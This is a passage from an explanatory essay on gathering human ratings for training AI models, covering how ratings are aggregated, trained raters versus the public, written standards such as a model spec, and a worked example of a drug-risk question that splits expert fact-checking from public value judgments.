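This result is compatible with the advice to ask more people, because the formula describes how well a lab can estimate an average opinion, while the scores measured how well the robots moved. The larger pool may also have included more careless raters. But the result suggests that a lab recruiting a varied pool should record who gave each label and consider a model that can represent more than one set of preferences.

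How the lab combines ratings matters as well. When Ali and colleagues trained language models on every individual rating, toxicity fell 53% more than when they trained on the majority's rating. Averaging the ratings worked nearly as well, even though it leaves only one label per response, as taking the majority does, so the number of labels probably doesn't explain the difference. On a five-point scale, one person's strong objection can change the average but not the majority. Keeping only the responses that all raters agreed on worked worst, reducing toxicity by about a sixth as much as using every rating. A lab that removes disputed items to clean its data may therefore discard some of the most useful ones.

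### Trained raters and written standards

A lab can train raters to apply a written standard instead of asking the public. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, is one such standard. A standard makes labels more consistent, so that similar requests receive similar treatment whatever a rater's politics. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also argues that outsiders can understand and criticize a published standard.

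Specialists may also see dangers that the public misses. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a survey of about 1,000 people, participants judged one conversation at a time, so they could not tell whether a permissive rule would let someone manipulate people on a mass scale. OpenAI considered that risk in its own review.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) compared safety experts with a varied crowd on 350 conversations, many of them provocative. In 30% of the conversations, the experts chose unsafe and the crowd's majority chose safe, while the reverse happened in 4%. The experts may have recognized real dangers or had a lower tolerance for offensive content. They also write the guidelines that other raters follow, so their labels can't show whether those guidelines are right.

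The main objection to written standards is that their values come from whoever wrote them. Agreement among trained raters shows only that they understand the standard in the same way, yet once their labels are in a dataset, those values look like facts. In Rastogi and colleagues' study, raters trained on a safety policy missed a larger share of the images that the diverse panel found harmful for bias than of those it found harmful for sexual or violent content. The comparison probably exaggerates how much they missed, because the researchers deliberately chose images on which the policy raters had disagreed. The researchers also didn't know those raters' backgrounds, so they could not separate the effect of training from that of personal experience.

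Letting the public write the standard only partly solves the problem. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, one *CoVal* participant wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another wanted relevant Islamic context. The short version of the criteria keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt, and here it includes neither request. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this short version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

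The two positions are easier to reconcile if the lab separates writing the rules from applying them. Training helps labelers judge whether a response breaks a given rule, because that is close to a factual question. The people who have to live with a rule should judge whether it is a good one. OpenAI's survey tested this second kind of judgment. Participants' rankings matched those of an AI model applying the Model Spec about 80% of the time, and most of the disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and conspiracy theories. The 80% may be too high, because the model had learned from human preferences. OpenAI changed some rules in response and left others alone, but the company still decided which changes to accept.

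In *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety benchmark for several countries, local raters judge safety and cultural appropriateness separately and consult a written standard on borderline cases. But the benchmark used only four raters for each of its three language groups in India. If raters differ from one another as much as assumed earlier, four of them would leave a standard error of at least 10 points, no matter how many responses they labeled.

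### A medical question with a value judgment inside it

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to take a drug that lowers the ten-year risk of a stroke from 10% to 7% but raises the risk of serious bleeding from 2% to 4%. (The figures are invented.) Response A recommends the drug. Response B gives these figures and explains that the choice depends on which outcome the user fears more.

Among 100 people like this user, the drug would prevent three strokes and cause two serious bleeds, so it is worth taking only if the user considers a bleed less than 1.5 times as bad as a stroke. A doctor should check whether the figures for strokes and bleeds are right and apply to this user. The doctor can also describe what living with a stroke or a bleed is like, but has no special authority over how much weight the user should give each. Whether a chatbot should recommend a prescription drug at all is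 a separate question. The public's view matters there, alongside expert advice about the consequences.

If the lab only asks doctors which response is better, it can't separate these judgments afterwards. Suppose every doctor agrees on the facts, but 70% would take the drug and therefore prefer response A. The reward model will learn to favor recommending the drug, and labels from more doctors will strengthen that preference. Doctors may also have different ideas of good care. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that board-certified psychiatrists could not agree reliably on whether AI responses were therapeutically appropriate, and attributes this to differences in their professional frameworks and norms.

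It would be better to have two doctors check the facts first, then show the corrected responses to a sample of the public, because people who see the wrong bleeding risk are judging a different choice. At $180 an hour, two half-hour checks cost $180, and 1,000 public judgments at 75 cents each cost $750. The lab doesn't need 1,000 people for every drug if it asks them about a general rule, such as when a chatbot may recommend a treatment. The chatbot can ask each user how much risk they will accept.
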